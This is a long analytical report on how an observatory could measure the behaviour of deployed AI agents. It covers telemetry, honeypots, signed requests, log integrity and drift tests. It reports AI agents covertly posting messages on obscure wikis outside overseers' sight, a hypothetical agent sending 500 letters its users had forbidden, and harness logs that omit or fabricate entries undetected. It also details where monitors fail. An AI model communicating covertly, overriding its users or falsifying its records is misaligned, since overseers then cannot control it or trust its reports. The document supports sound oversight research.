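The researchers had only the messages, not the reasoning the agents wrote while working on their tasks. OpenAI has that reasoning, along with the number of agents that took the test and never used the wiki. Without this information, outsiders can't tell whether one agent in ten posted or one in 10,000, or whether the agents came up with the idea separately or picked it up during training.

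### Estimating the number of undiscovered sites

Within hours of the publication, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was sharing more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reports that he had given the published data to his own agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers that soon had a list of at least 14 websites. Most of these finds were just a handful of posts, many lacked independent confirmation, and nobody had traced most of the sites to a particular company.

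Others reached different totals. Satter and Seetharaman reported on 9 September, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, that Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI had counted 18 new sites and Von Arx's group had counted 23. "We have no idea how much is out there," Von Arx told Reuters. One of the new sites was a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had set up in 2008. Agents made close to 30 edits there between May and July, according to *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026).

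Ecologists face the same problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method is called capture–recapture, and its simplest formula is:

estimated total = first count × second count / number found both times

Suppose one search finds 14 sites and another finds 10, with seven in common. The second search found half of the first search's sites. If it also found half of all sites, the total is 20 (14 × 10 / 7). Together, the two searches found 17 different sites, so about three remain undiscovered.

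The estimate assumes that the searches were independent, but the searches for agent posts were far from independent. Wiedermann-Möller started from the first team's data. Many of the other investigators matched text or usernames from DseWiki, or looked for the same obscure questions, such as one about cancer rates in Iowa. They would all tend to find sites where agents had reused those names and phrases, and to miss other sites.

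Suppose there are 40 sites, but only 20 contain anything resembling the posts on DseWiki. If two searches find 14 and 10 of those 20, they will have about seven in common. The formula again gives 20, which is the correct number of sites with similar posts but half the true total.

Errors can also push the estimate up. If volunteers divide the internet among themselves to avoid duplicating work, the two searches will have fewer sites in common. With two in common instead of seven, the estimate would be 70. False finds also raise the estimate. If four of the first 14 sites turned out to contain ordinary spam that the second search had rightly ignored, removing them would lower the estimate from 20 to about 14.

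The searchers would also need to agree on what counts as one site. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer, provides hosting and software for six of the affected wikis, which one investigator might count as six sites and another as one. Nobody could apply the formula to the figures Reuters published, because Reuters reported the totals but not how much the lists overlapped, beyond a core set that most investigators had found.

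An observatory could do better by planning two searches that use different evidence. One team might look for suspicious text while another asked website hosts about bursts of edits from cloud services. Neither would see the other's results until both had finished. The observatory could also test a search by asking website owners to host harmless test posts. If 50 sites hosted them and the search found 20 of those sites, its sensitivity would be about 40%. Finding real posts on 14 sites would then suggest that about 35 sites had them, provided the test posts were as hard to find as real ones.

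### Decoy servers and signed visits

An observatory can wait for agents to come to it instead of searching for them. A decoy server, or honeypot, looks like a real system, but nobody has an ordinary reason to use it. Most of its visitors will be simple scripts that scan the whole internet. To pick out agents, the operator can add a written request, such as to repeat a particular word, that a script would ignore but a language model might follow. The speed of the reply helps distinguish an agent from a human.

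A decoy wiki would have recorded every edit in full, including the short ones, and no moderator would have deleted anything. But an observatory would need many decoys. Suppose agents choose 25 sites at random from 100,000 neglected wikis and forums. If 200 of those sites are decoys, the agents have about a 5% chance of using at least one. With 5,000 decoys, the chance is about 72%.

Real agents don't choose at random, so decoys that resemble the sites they already use should attract more of them, but the number of visits then depends heavily on how attractive the decoys are. Decoys can give early warning of a new kind of behaviour, but they can't measure how common it is among all agents. If the observatory keeps its decoys unchanged for years, a rise in visits may at least show a trend, unless agents learn to recognise the decoys.

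Decoys also don't show who sent the agent. A name is easy to fake, and an Azure address identifies only the cloud service. Signed requests are more reliable. The company that runs an agent uses a secret key to sign each request the agent sends to a website, and the website checks the signature against the company's published public key. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the secret key. Web Bot Auth is one such scheme.

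If OpenAI's systems had automatically signed everything its agents sent to the internet, DseWiki's owner could have identified the source in May. The company's network would have to add the signature, because an agent that is breaking its rules can't be relied on to identify itself. Traffic that left by another route would still be unsigned.

Signatures could also help measure agents that never write in public. The insurer's claims agents would not appear on Moltbook, but they might visit a garage's website to check the price of a repair. If suppliers signed these visits, the observatory could count them at a random sample of websites and estimate how much agent traffic each supplier sends. The estimate would cover only suppliers that sign, and more signing would look like more traffic, so the observatory would also need to track what share of agent visits carry a signature. A signature that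 names the supplier does not show which customer's agent made the visit, or whether a hundred visits came from one run or a hundred.

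## Usage records from the companies that build and run agents

A website can tell which company sent an agent if the visit is signed. Only the companies that build or run the agent have records of the task, the customer and all the runs that never visited a website. Anthropic has published several sets of figures from such records.

### Run length, approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy used two sources. One was a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made by customers' software. The other was Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions. There it measured the length of turns, its term for the stretch of work before the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

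The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks also contributed. An observatory would need to publish both figures to show that the longest turns grew while nearly all use looked the same as before.

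Run length is a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model finishes the same work sooner. Anthropic therefore also counted approvals and interruptions. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action unless the user switches on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer checking every action and instead intervening when something goes wrong.

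The share of users who approve automatically could also rise because people who reach 750 sessions differ from those who give up early. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If 12 of the 20 and 18 of the 80 reach 750 sessions, the share rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits. Comparing each person's early and later sessions would show whether individuals' habits change.

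Claude judged that about 80% of the customers' tool calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% appeared to involve a human. Anthropic's checks found that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, which inflates these figures. But Claude would miss a person who reviews the agent's work later in the customer's own software.

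Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The figure is low partly because it counts calls rather than runs. If the insurer's agents made 20 calls per run, and irreversible calls occurred at random at the same rate, about 15% of runs would contain at least one.

### How Clio summarises conversations

For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not read the transcripts behind these figures. The company analyses its traffic with a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. The paper *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool works on ordinary chats.

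First, a language model answers set questions about each conversation, such as what the user wanted, while leaving out names and other private details. Software then turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm groups the embeddings into clusters. "Write to a customer about a burst pipe" would probably be in the same cluster as "draft a letter about storm damage".

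Clio next discards clusters that come from too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper about extracting private information from summaries like Clio's, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. A model then reads samples from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a summary, again without private details. A model also checks the summaries and removes any that still contain private details. Finally, Clio arranges the clusters into a hierarchy, and analysts browse their titles and sizes.

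Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they knew. It assigned 94% to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In an audit of 5,000 real conversations, no private information reached the final clusters. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Aggregation can reveal things that no single conversation shows. Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were using Claude to write spam for search engines. But aggregation would probably hide the insurer's 500 forbidden letters. They would be about burst pipes and storm damage, like the letters that handlers wanted to send, so Clio would group them all under a title such as "draft letters to policyholders".

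Analysts could add a question about whether the agent did something its user had forbidden. They would get a percentage, but could not open the flagged runs to check for false alarms. Since all 500 letters came from one customer, the minimum cluster size might remove them anyway. The autonomy study left out tasks that only a few customers were doing. This protects those customers, but a new kind of misbehaviour is likely to start with only a few customers, so an observatory could not rely on Clio for early warnings.

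### Outside researchers and newer figures

In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI-evaluation non-profit METR, design their own studies of its data. Each group used Anthropic Insights to analyse about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The contracts limited Anthropic's review to accuracy, users' privacy, confidential information and information that could help people break its rules, and the groups could publish findings the company disliked.

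Anthropic altered or removed some categories that described how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers which ones and why. This affected less than 5% of the categories and conversations in each study. That hardly matters for most questions, but the affected data could be the most useful part for an observatory of misbehaviour.

The wording of the questions caused more trouble. Anthropic's own staff revise theirs over several weeks, but repeated privacy reviews made this impractical for outsiders. The outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that they could read. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, so some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's data. The Stanford group found that over half of conversations involved people delegating consequential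 tasks, though that figure depends on how Claude interpreted "consequential".

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each prompt led to about ten agent actions. Anthropic checked some of Claude's labels against telemetry, without anyone reading a session. Over 90% of the sessions that Claude labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes.

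These results do not extend the February series, because decisions and actions per prompt are new measures and can't show whether turns kept getting longer. The June study also leaves out non-interactive use, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity, and this could affect its trends. For example, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October and April. If users had started handing routine fixes to agents that run unattended, the share would have fallen even if agents were fixing as much code as ever.

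### Why the shares of software work cannot be averaged

Software engineering made up nearly 50% of the tool calls in Anthropic's February study. In the comparison that accompanied the study of 177,000 tools, computing and mathematics accounted for 30.4% of queries to Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, and 58.0% of tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter. Averaging the last two figures would not give a meaningful share, because queries and tokens are different units.

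Suppose agents do 100 tasks, 30 of which involve coding. Each coding task takes 20 tool calls and 100,000 tokens, and each of the others takes five calls and 10,000 tokens.

| Unit | Coding | Other | Coding's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Tool calls | 600 | 350 | 63% |
| Tokens | 3,000,000 | 700,000 | 81% |

The same work has three very different shares. An observatory could convert one unit into another if it knew the number of tokens per task for each kind of work, but the populations would still differ. Comet's users chose a browser that can act for them, and according to Anthropic's summary of research on Perplexity's usage, the tasks were mostly productivity and learning. OpenRouter's customers are largely developers who want one connection to many companies' models, and its tokens include ordinary chat as well as agents' work. To combine the two, the observatory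 would need the total number of tasks on each service so that it could give the larger one more weight.

User counts also depend on how a company defines a user. *Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) quotes Microsoft's definition of an active user of its Copilot assistant as someone who performed at least one intentional action in the past 28 days. A claims handler who tried the assistant once would count as much as one who used it for every claim. Microsoft also defines a habitual user as someone who used Copilot in at least nine of the past twelve weeks. If a company switched its headline figure from active to habitual users, the number would drop even though nobody had stopped using the product.

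### Asking the builders

Usage records rarely show why a company built an agent or what happens to the agent's work afterwards. *Measuring Agents in Production* instead surveyed the people who build agents, using a 47-question survey circulated between July and October 2025 through conferences, online courses, LinkedIn, Discord and X. The main results cover the 86 of 306 respondents whose systems were explicitly in production or a pilot.

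The team also interviewed the builders of 20 deployed systems. It began with contacts at large technology companies and then looked for builders in other industries, regions and sizes of company, though most of those interviewed were in the Americas. Some companies' policies kept their engineers from taking part.

Respondents could skip any question, so each result is based on few answers. Eighty per cent of the 66 who gave reasons for using agents mentioned higher productivity, and 66% of the 53 who answered about speed could accept a wait of minutes or longer. Even if those 53 had been a random sample, the 66% figure would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

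The interviews are more useful because they explain things that would be puzzling from telemetry alone. One team kept an old model running alongside newer ones because upgrades could break its agents. This would look like a delay in upgrading to the company hosting the model. In many systems, a human expert made the final check, which the host would not see either. Three of the 20 teams used open-weight models, and their runs may be missing from every AI company's records.

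Builders can describe how they meant a system to work and still be wrong about how people use it. The insurer's engineers might truthfully say that a handler approves every letter, while in the logs most handlers click "approve" within two seconds. An observatory should therefore give the survey to the same operators whose logs it samples.

### Who writes the log

Those logs might be wrong. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) audited sixteen frameworks, the software kits that developers use to build or run agents. In all sixteen, only the harness wrote the record, and an outsider could not check that record without trusting the harness. Only three frameworks had a log that the harness could add to but not rewrite. A language model judged each framework and had to quote the relevant code, and a model from another company agreed with fifteen of the sixteen verdicts.

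A log can be misleading without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the harness rejected the reply and prompted the model to send a single call, but recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the records lacked tool calls for this or a similar reason. Across five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those 33 came from SWE-agent. An observatory that used these records to compare attempted tool calls across harnesses would have undercounted SWE-agent's.

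A digital seal does not solve this. The seal is a code computed from a record's contents, so checking it reveals any later edit. Dai and colleagues made a harness called aider leave out a reply in 14 runs and insert an invented sentence in another 14. All 28 records passed the seal check because nobody had changed them since the harness wrote them.

Three language models read the records and correctly identified the fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, but both the models and human readers were poor at spotting tampering. When the researchers changed one item in each of 115 records, one model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered copies, but also 42% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the originals.

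The method that worked was to compare the log with a second record kept outside the harness. This record captured the messages between the harness and the model, and the actions the harness took on the computer. The harness omitted any item that appears only in the second record and fabricated any that appears only in the log. The researchers set their rules for detecting alterations before testing them on runs with a model from a third company. The rules caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. They also caught 109 of another 115 altered records, which were in five formats.

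These are very good results, but the runs were coding tasks of seven minutes at most, and 84 records are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. No false alarms in 84 records is compatible with a true rate of about 3.5%, which would mean about 35,000 false alarms in the insurer's million runs.

The company that hosts the model may already have half of the second record. In the runs with the third company's model, that company's stored copy of every call matched the researchers' outside record exactly. If the insurer logged 19 million tool calls for November and the host logged 20 million, the observatory would know that something was missing. The insurer's mail server could supply the other half, a record of the letters themselves.

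Another option is to record what an agent does to the computer it runs on. *AgentSpy* (2026) does this without modifying the agent or relying on what it reports. The paper mentions a case OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent already had the data it needed but uploaded it to a public website to get a link it could cite. An agent might leave that out of its report, but the upload would still pass through the computer's network connection.

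A second record also creates a second copy of private data. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) leaves open for discussion who could keep an independent record and what privacy obligations it would create. *Soei* (2026), a study of 45 coding sessions, found that raw logs routinely contained passwords and keys to other systems, and that keeping only a limited history lost the long sessions, which held half the evidence. An observatory would have to remove such credentials before storing anything, and draw its sample before operators delete their longest runs.

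### Following the same agent over time

Even accurate logs may not show which runs belong to the same agent. Researchers who examined the four most widely used agent frameworks reportedly found no persistent agent identifiers and no record of which humans had approved which tasks. This account comes from Le Fil IA's *Il faut d'urgence surveiller en temps réel les actions des agents d'IA* (2026), an AI-written French summary of an opinion article in MIT Technology Review.

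A panel needs persistent identifiers because it follows the same instances over time. In November, 200 of the insurer's 10,000 instances sent a forbidden letter. Suppose 200 instances also send one in December. If the fault occurs at random, only about four instances should appear in both months. If nearly all 200 appear in both, something about those instances is probably wrong, such as a bad setting or a corrupted memory, and the insurer can fix them without replacing the model. Without persistent identifiers, the insurer couldn't tell which of these had happened.

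Temporary identifiers also distort the rates. If every instance got a new identifier on each of November's 20 working days, the insurer would appear to have 200,000 instances. At most 500 of them would have sent a forbidden letter, so the share of instances that sent one would fall from 2% to 0.25% or less.

Persistent identifiers need rules for deciding when an agent is still the same one. A model upgrade should not change the identifier, or the observatory would lose track of its whole panel on the day of the upgrade. It should instead record the new version beside the old identifier. Copies are harder to handle. AI Frontiers points out that agents can split, clone themselves or merge, and argues that identifiers should record an agent's ancestry. An observatory could then count an agent and its seventeen copies as one family or as eighteen agents, and publish both counts.

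The same article proposes pseudonymous identifiers, which tie an agent to a responsible person or company without naming them in every transaction. The identifiers are "pairwise", which normally means that an agent shows a different one to each party it deals with. A garage and a hospital then couldn't tell that they had dealt with the same agent. But the observatory couldn't match the insurer's logs with the host's either, unless the issuer supplied the link.

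An identifier for the agent would also not show which person approved its work. *Auditable Agents* (2026) finds that existing monitoring tools do not establish who was responsible for an action. The insurer would need each log entry to include a code for the handler as well as one for the agent.

### How far to rely on company data

An observatory would struggle to estimate the rate of rare events without company data. Measuring a rate of one in 2,000 takes about 200,000 runs, which a model could read for about $100 at Clio's price per conversation. Agent runs are longer than chats, so the actual cost might be many times higher, but it would still be much less than the cost of recruiting enough volunteers. Companies also know the total number of runs, which is needed to calculate a rate and is missing from public collections of incidents.

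Where no law compels disclosure, companies choose what to publish. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages AI companies from releasing usage data even when the public would benefit. A company can also mislead people with figures that are all correct. Suppose it tracks 20 measures that go up and down at random. About ten will improve each quarter, and if the company publishes only those, it will appear to make progress every quarter. The observatory should agree on the list of measures in advance and publish all of them every quarter. When a definition changes, it should report the measure under both the old and new definitions for a time.

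Even well-intentioned developers need outside checks, since they have sometimes been slow to notice faults in their own services. The pilot with outside researchers was an advance because the researchers chose the questions, but Anthropic still supplied the conversations and Claude classified them. Imperial College London audited the privacy of the results, not the accuracy of Claude's classifications.

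To check the model's labels, an observatory could ask several hundred users for permission to have people read their sessions, then compare the readers' labels with the model's. Volunteers are not typical users, but their sessions would be real. Anthropic warns that Claude Code sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as ground truth. Readers would therefore do better with narrow questions that can be checked against other records. For example, instead of judging whether a session "succeeded", which is a matter of opinion, they could judge whether the agent sent an email after its handler had said to hold it, which the mail server's records would show.

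## Repeated tests of hosted models: how to detect drift

Usage records show what agents did for customers, but customers bring different tasks every month. An observatory can rule out this variation as the cause of a change in behavior by giving a hosted model the same tasks repeatedly. A well-known early test of GPT-4 shows how this method can mislead.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. In one test, the model had to decide whether a number was prime. The paper's first version used 500 numbers, all prime, and GPT-4's score dropped from 97.6% to 2.4%. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called this "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy".

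The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor disputed that GPT-4 had got worse in AI Snake Oil's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*. They found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite" (not prime). On a test made up only of primes, the March version would therefore get nearly full marks and the June version almost none, even if neither could do the arithmetic. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) said there was no evidence that the model had lost capability, but that its behaviour in response to certain prompts had changed.

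Chen and colleagues revised the test to include 500 composite numbers. GPT-4's score still fell, from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the June version. Always answering "prime" would have scored 50%, so with this prompt the March version was doing more than guessing. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step. The March version did so, in answers that averaged 638 characters, but the June version's answers averaged four characters, too short to contain any steps. When the researchers removed the instruction, the scores were 59.6% and 51.0%, a much smaller fall.

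Most of the fall therefore came from the June version not following an instruction. It might still have identified primes if a different prompt had led it to write out the steps, but that would not have helped a customer whose software relied on the old prompt. An observatory could test each task with the original wording and a few alternatives. If only the original wording fails, the model can probably still do the task but now responds differently to that prompt.

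### Detecting an unannounced change

The two versions of GPT-4 had dates in their names, so customers could tell that they differed. But a company can also change a hosted model without telling anyone. For example, it might save money by storing the model's parameters with fewer digits, which is called quantisation.

One way to detect drift in a hosted model is to repeatedly ask it the same set of questions with known answers, but this can be expensive. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

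Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text of the answers instead, so nobody has to know which answers are right. They collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a trusted copy of the model (A) and from the hosted one (B). For every pair of answers to the same prompt, they count the positions where both have the same token. They then calculate:

discrepancy = average match within A + average match within B − 2 × average match between A and B

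If answers match in 12 positions on average within each set but only 9 between the sets, the discrepancy is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To check whether chance could explain this, a computer shuffles the answers between the two sets 1,000 times and recalculates the discrepancy each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the tester concludes that the models differ. This two-sample test can also compare a hosted model's answers with its own from a month earlier.

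In simulations, the test caught a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues then checked 31 hosted copies of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, for less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the version Meta released. However, the detection rate depends a lot on the model and the alteration. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test detected quantisation of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and often only about 5%, which is no better than chance. It also found large discrepancies between copies of the same model running on different software.

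Token probabilities carry more information than text. Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write, and some companies let customers see the highest ones. If an update raises the probability of one token from 50% to 52%, detecting the change by counting written answers would take about 9,800 answers before the update and as many after it. The reported probability shows the change almost directly, although it varies slightly because servers process requests in different batches.

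In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token back and averaged the reported log probabilities over repeated requests. This could detect a change as small as a single step of additional training. But only 23% of the hosted models they could reach on OpenRouter reported log probabilities.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses prompts where two tokens tie for the highest probability. With randomness set to the minimum, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts it varies between the two. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two answers disappears. An unchanged model would give the same answer three times in a row on a quarter of such prompts, but it would do this on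 five prompts at once only about once in 1,000 rounds. Three answers to each of five prompts are therefore usually enough to detect a change. The researchers found at least one tied prompt for 78% of the 131 hosted models they searched.

This table compares how well the methods detect small, deliberate changes to a model. AUC is the chance that a method gives an altered model a higher score than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs assume hourly tests at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

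| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |
| Token probabilities | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Tied prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |

The last row comes from the 2026 paper, which used a different mix of models and alterations, so the small gap between the last two methods means little. Both differ greatly in cost from the first two.

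The cheap methods also flagged changes in commercial services. Tracking token probabilities revealed 37 possible changes across 189 hosted models over about four months, 34 of them in open-weight models. The researchers asked four of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Two declined to give details and two did not reply, so nobody outside the companies knows how many of the flagged changes were real. Testing with tied prompts revealed possible changes in eight of 53 hosted models over 23 days. One of these matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to a newer one.

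None of these methods shows whether a model became better or worse, or whether it now breaks more of its users' instructions. An observatory could run one of these cheap tests every hour and start a full set of agent tasks whenever the test detects a change. It would need a fallback, because companies can obstruct such tests. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began requiring requests for GPT-4.1 through OpenRouter to allow at least 16 tokens of output.

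### A test based on the choice of tools

Text-based tests are harder to use on agents. The company that hosts a model often adds hidden instructions, which change the wording of answers even when the model is the same. Sometimes the interface returns only a tool call, with no text to test.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares models by the tools they choose. Each model receives a request, such as scheduling a meeting, and several tools that would do the job equally well. Models showed stable preferences among these tools. A test with 20 such situations, each repeated 50 times, distinguished all 630 pairs of different models. The 1,000 requests cost less than $1.

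The researchers then kept five models unchanged and varied only the hidden instructions, in 15 trials. The tool test wrongly reported a different model once (7%). Model Equality Testing did so ten times (67%), and another text-based test eight times (53%). With only 15 trials, the tool test's true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 30%.

An observatory could test both the text a model writes and the tools it chooses. If the text changes but the tool choices don't, the company has more likely changed its instructions to the model than the model itself. Neither test would be conclusive, since long instructions can change tool choices too.

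### How many runs a fall takes to detect

To learn whether agents are getting worse at their work, an observatory has to run them on real tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of test runs, and the observatory wants to notice if that falls to 75%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real fall (the power). The usual formula is:

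runs per round = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p*₁ is 0.80 and *p*₂ is 0.75, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. The result is 7.85 × 0.3475 / 0.0025, or about 1,090 runs in each round. With only 100 runs per round, the observatory would detect the fall about 13% of the time. Detecting a fall half as large would take roughly four times as many runs, or about 4,200 per round.

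Agent runs can be expensive. Gertler and colleagues mention a model that produced a computer game in 20 minutes for $9, but the game didn't work. In a more elaborate harness, the model took six hours and $200 to produce a working one. A round of 1,090 runs would cost about $9,800 at the lower price and $218,000 at the higher.

Repeating the same tasks in each round somewhat reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose the agent always succeeds at 60% of the tasks and succeeds half the time at the rest, which averages 80%. The easy tasks then add no random variation, and if the whole drop in success rate comes from the hard ones, about 610 runs per round are enough. The conclusion would apply only to the tasks tested, though, so running ten tasks 61 times each would give a poor idea of how the agent does on others, however precise the score for those ten.

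### Adding up small falls

Comparing each round only with the one before wastes information, because several slightly bad rounds in a row are more worrying than one. The cumulative-sum rule, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds them up:

S = max(0, previous S + baseline − observed − k)

The baseline is the normal success rate, and *k* is an allowance for falls too small to matter. S grows when results are worse than the allowance and shrinks when they are better, but never drops below zero. When S passes a chosen level, the rule raises an alarm. With a baseline of 0.80, a *k* of 0.02 and an alarm level of 0.10, five rounds might go like this:

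| Round | Observed success | Baseline − observed − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | −0.01 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

The alarm comes in round five, although no single round was more than five points below normal.

With 100 runs a day, this rule would detect a sudden fall from 80% to 75% after about four days on average, or 400 runs. It would also raise a false alarm roughly every 70 days. Raising the alarm level to 0.20 would reduce false alarms to about one every 940 days but increase the average delay to about a week. These estimates assume a precisely measured baseline, so the first rounds should include more runs.

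The baseline also has to stay fixed. If the observatory reset it every month to the latest result, an agent that lost one percentage point a month could fall from 80% to 68% in a year without an alarm. Because this rule detects only falls, the observatory needs a second sum with the signs reversed to detect a rise, for example in the rate of forbidden actions.

### A hundred tests a day

An observatory would follow many agents on many kinds of task. If it ran 100 tests a day at the 5% significance level and nothing had changed, it would get about five false alarms a day, or 1,800 a year. Its staff would soon stop investigating them. Testing 189 hosted models every hour at the same level would produce about 227 false alarms a day.

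With a stricter significance level of 0.05% per test, 100 daily tests would give one false alarm about every 20 days, but detecting the fall from 80% to 75% would take about 2,600 runs per round instead of 1,090. Repeating only the tests that raise an alarm, using new runs, would take fewer runs. If an alarm counts only when the second test also raises one, five false alarms a day become one every four days. The second test would also miss some real falls, so the chance of catching one drops from 80% to 64%.

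Chauvin and colleagues were even stricter in their 2025 study of token probabilities. They reported a change only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. They could not check which alarms were real, so they chose to miss small changes.

### Four causes of the same fall

A genuine fall in success can come from the model, the harness, the mix of users and tasks, or the grader that decides what counts as success. The mix can lower an average even if the agent does every kind of task as well as before. Suppose the insurer's claims agents handle two kinds of task:

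| Task | Runs in January | Success | Runs in June | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple letters | 800 | 90% | 700 | 90% |
| Disputed claims | 200 | 40% | 300 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 80% | 1,000 | 75% |

The insurer's staff may have begun to trust the agents with harder work. To remove this effect, the observatory can weight June's success rates by January's mix of tasks, which gives 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%. A fixed set of test tasks needs no such adjustment, but it removes the effect only from the test results.

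An observatory that keeps its old runs can easily check the grader by having June's grader mark January's runs again. If they now score 75% instead of 80%, the difference comes from the grader, because the runs are the same. The grader's errors bias each score, but if the observatory knows the error rates, it can apply the prevalence correction used in disease testing. Fixed marking rules can also make a change in answer format look like a change in accuracy. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 often wrote "No" before reasoning its way to the correct conclusion that a number was prime, and Chen and colleagues marked these answers wrong. The June version reasoned first, and its score rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

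The observatory can separate the effects of the model and the harness by swapping one at a time. If January's model scores 80% in January's harness and 76% in June's, the harness accounts for most of a five-point fall. This test requires saved copies of old harnesses and continued access to old models, which companies eventually retire. An open-weight model run on the observatory's own computers would be a further control. If its score also falls in an unchanged harness, the cause is probably the grader or a change in the test environment, such as a website's new layout.

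### Faults that users noticed first

Anthropic has twice published an account of a decline in its service that its own checks had missed. The first decline was in August and September 2025. *Model output quality* (2025), the company's public incident record, describes two bugs. One lowered the quality of some answers from Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and its impact grew from 29 August. The other affected Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic credited detailed user reports with helping it find the bugs. Chauvin and colleagues note that the problems went undetected for weeks, although they affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at their peak.

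Sample size helps explain the delay. Suppose a bug cuts the success rate of the requests it affects from 80% to 50%. If it affects 16% of requests, the overall success rate falls by about five points, which takes roughly 1,100 test runs to detect. If it affects only 1%, the overall rate falls by 0.3 points, and detection takes about 280,000 runs. A user whose requests keep hitting the bug will notice much sooner, so an observatory should compare results by server, region and customer as well as overall.

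The second case was in spring 2026 and involved the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes:

| Dates | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Lower default reasoning effort | Faster but less capable work |
| 26 March to 10 April | Bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | Forgetful and repetitive behaviour |
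| 16 to 20 April | Instruction to write less | Worse code |

The API was unaffected, so all the hosted-model tests described above would have found nothing wrong, even if they had run hourly throughout. To catch such faults, an observatory has to test the complete product that customers use.

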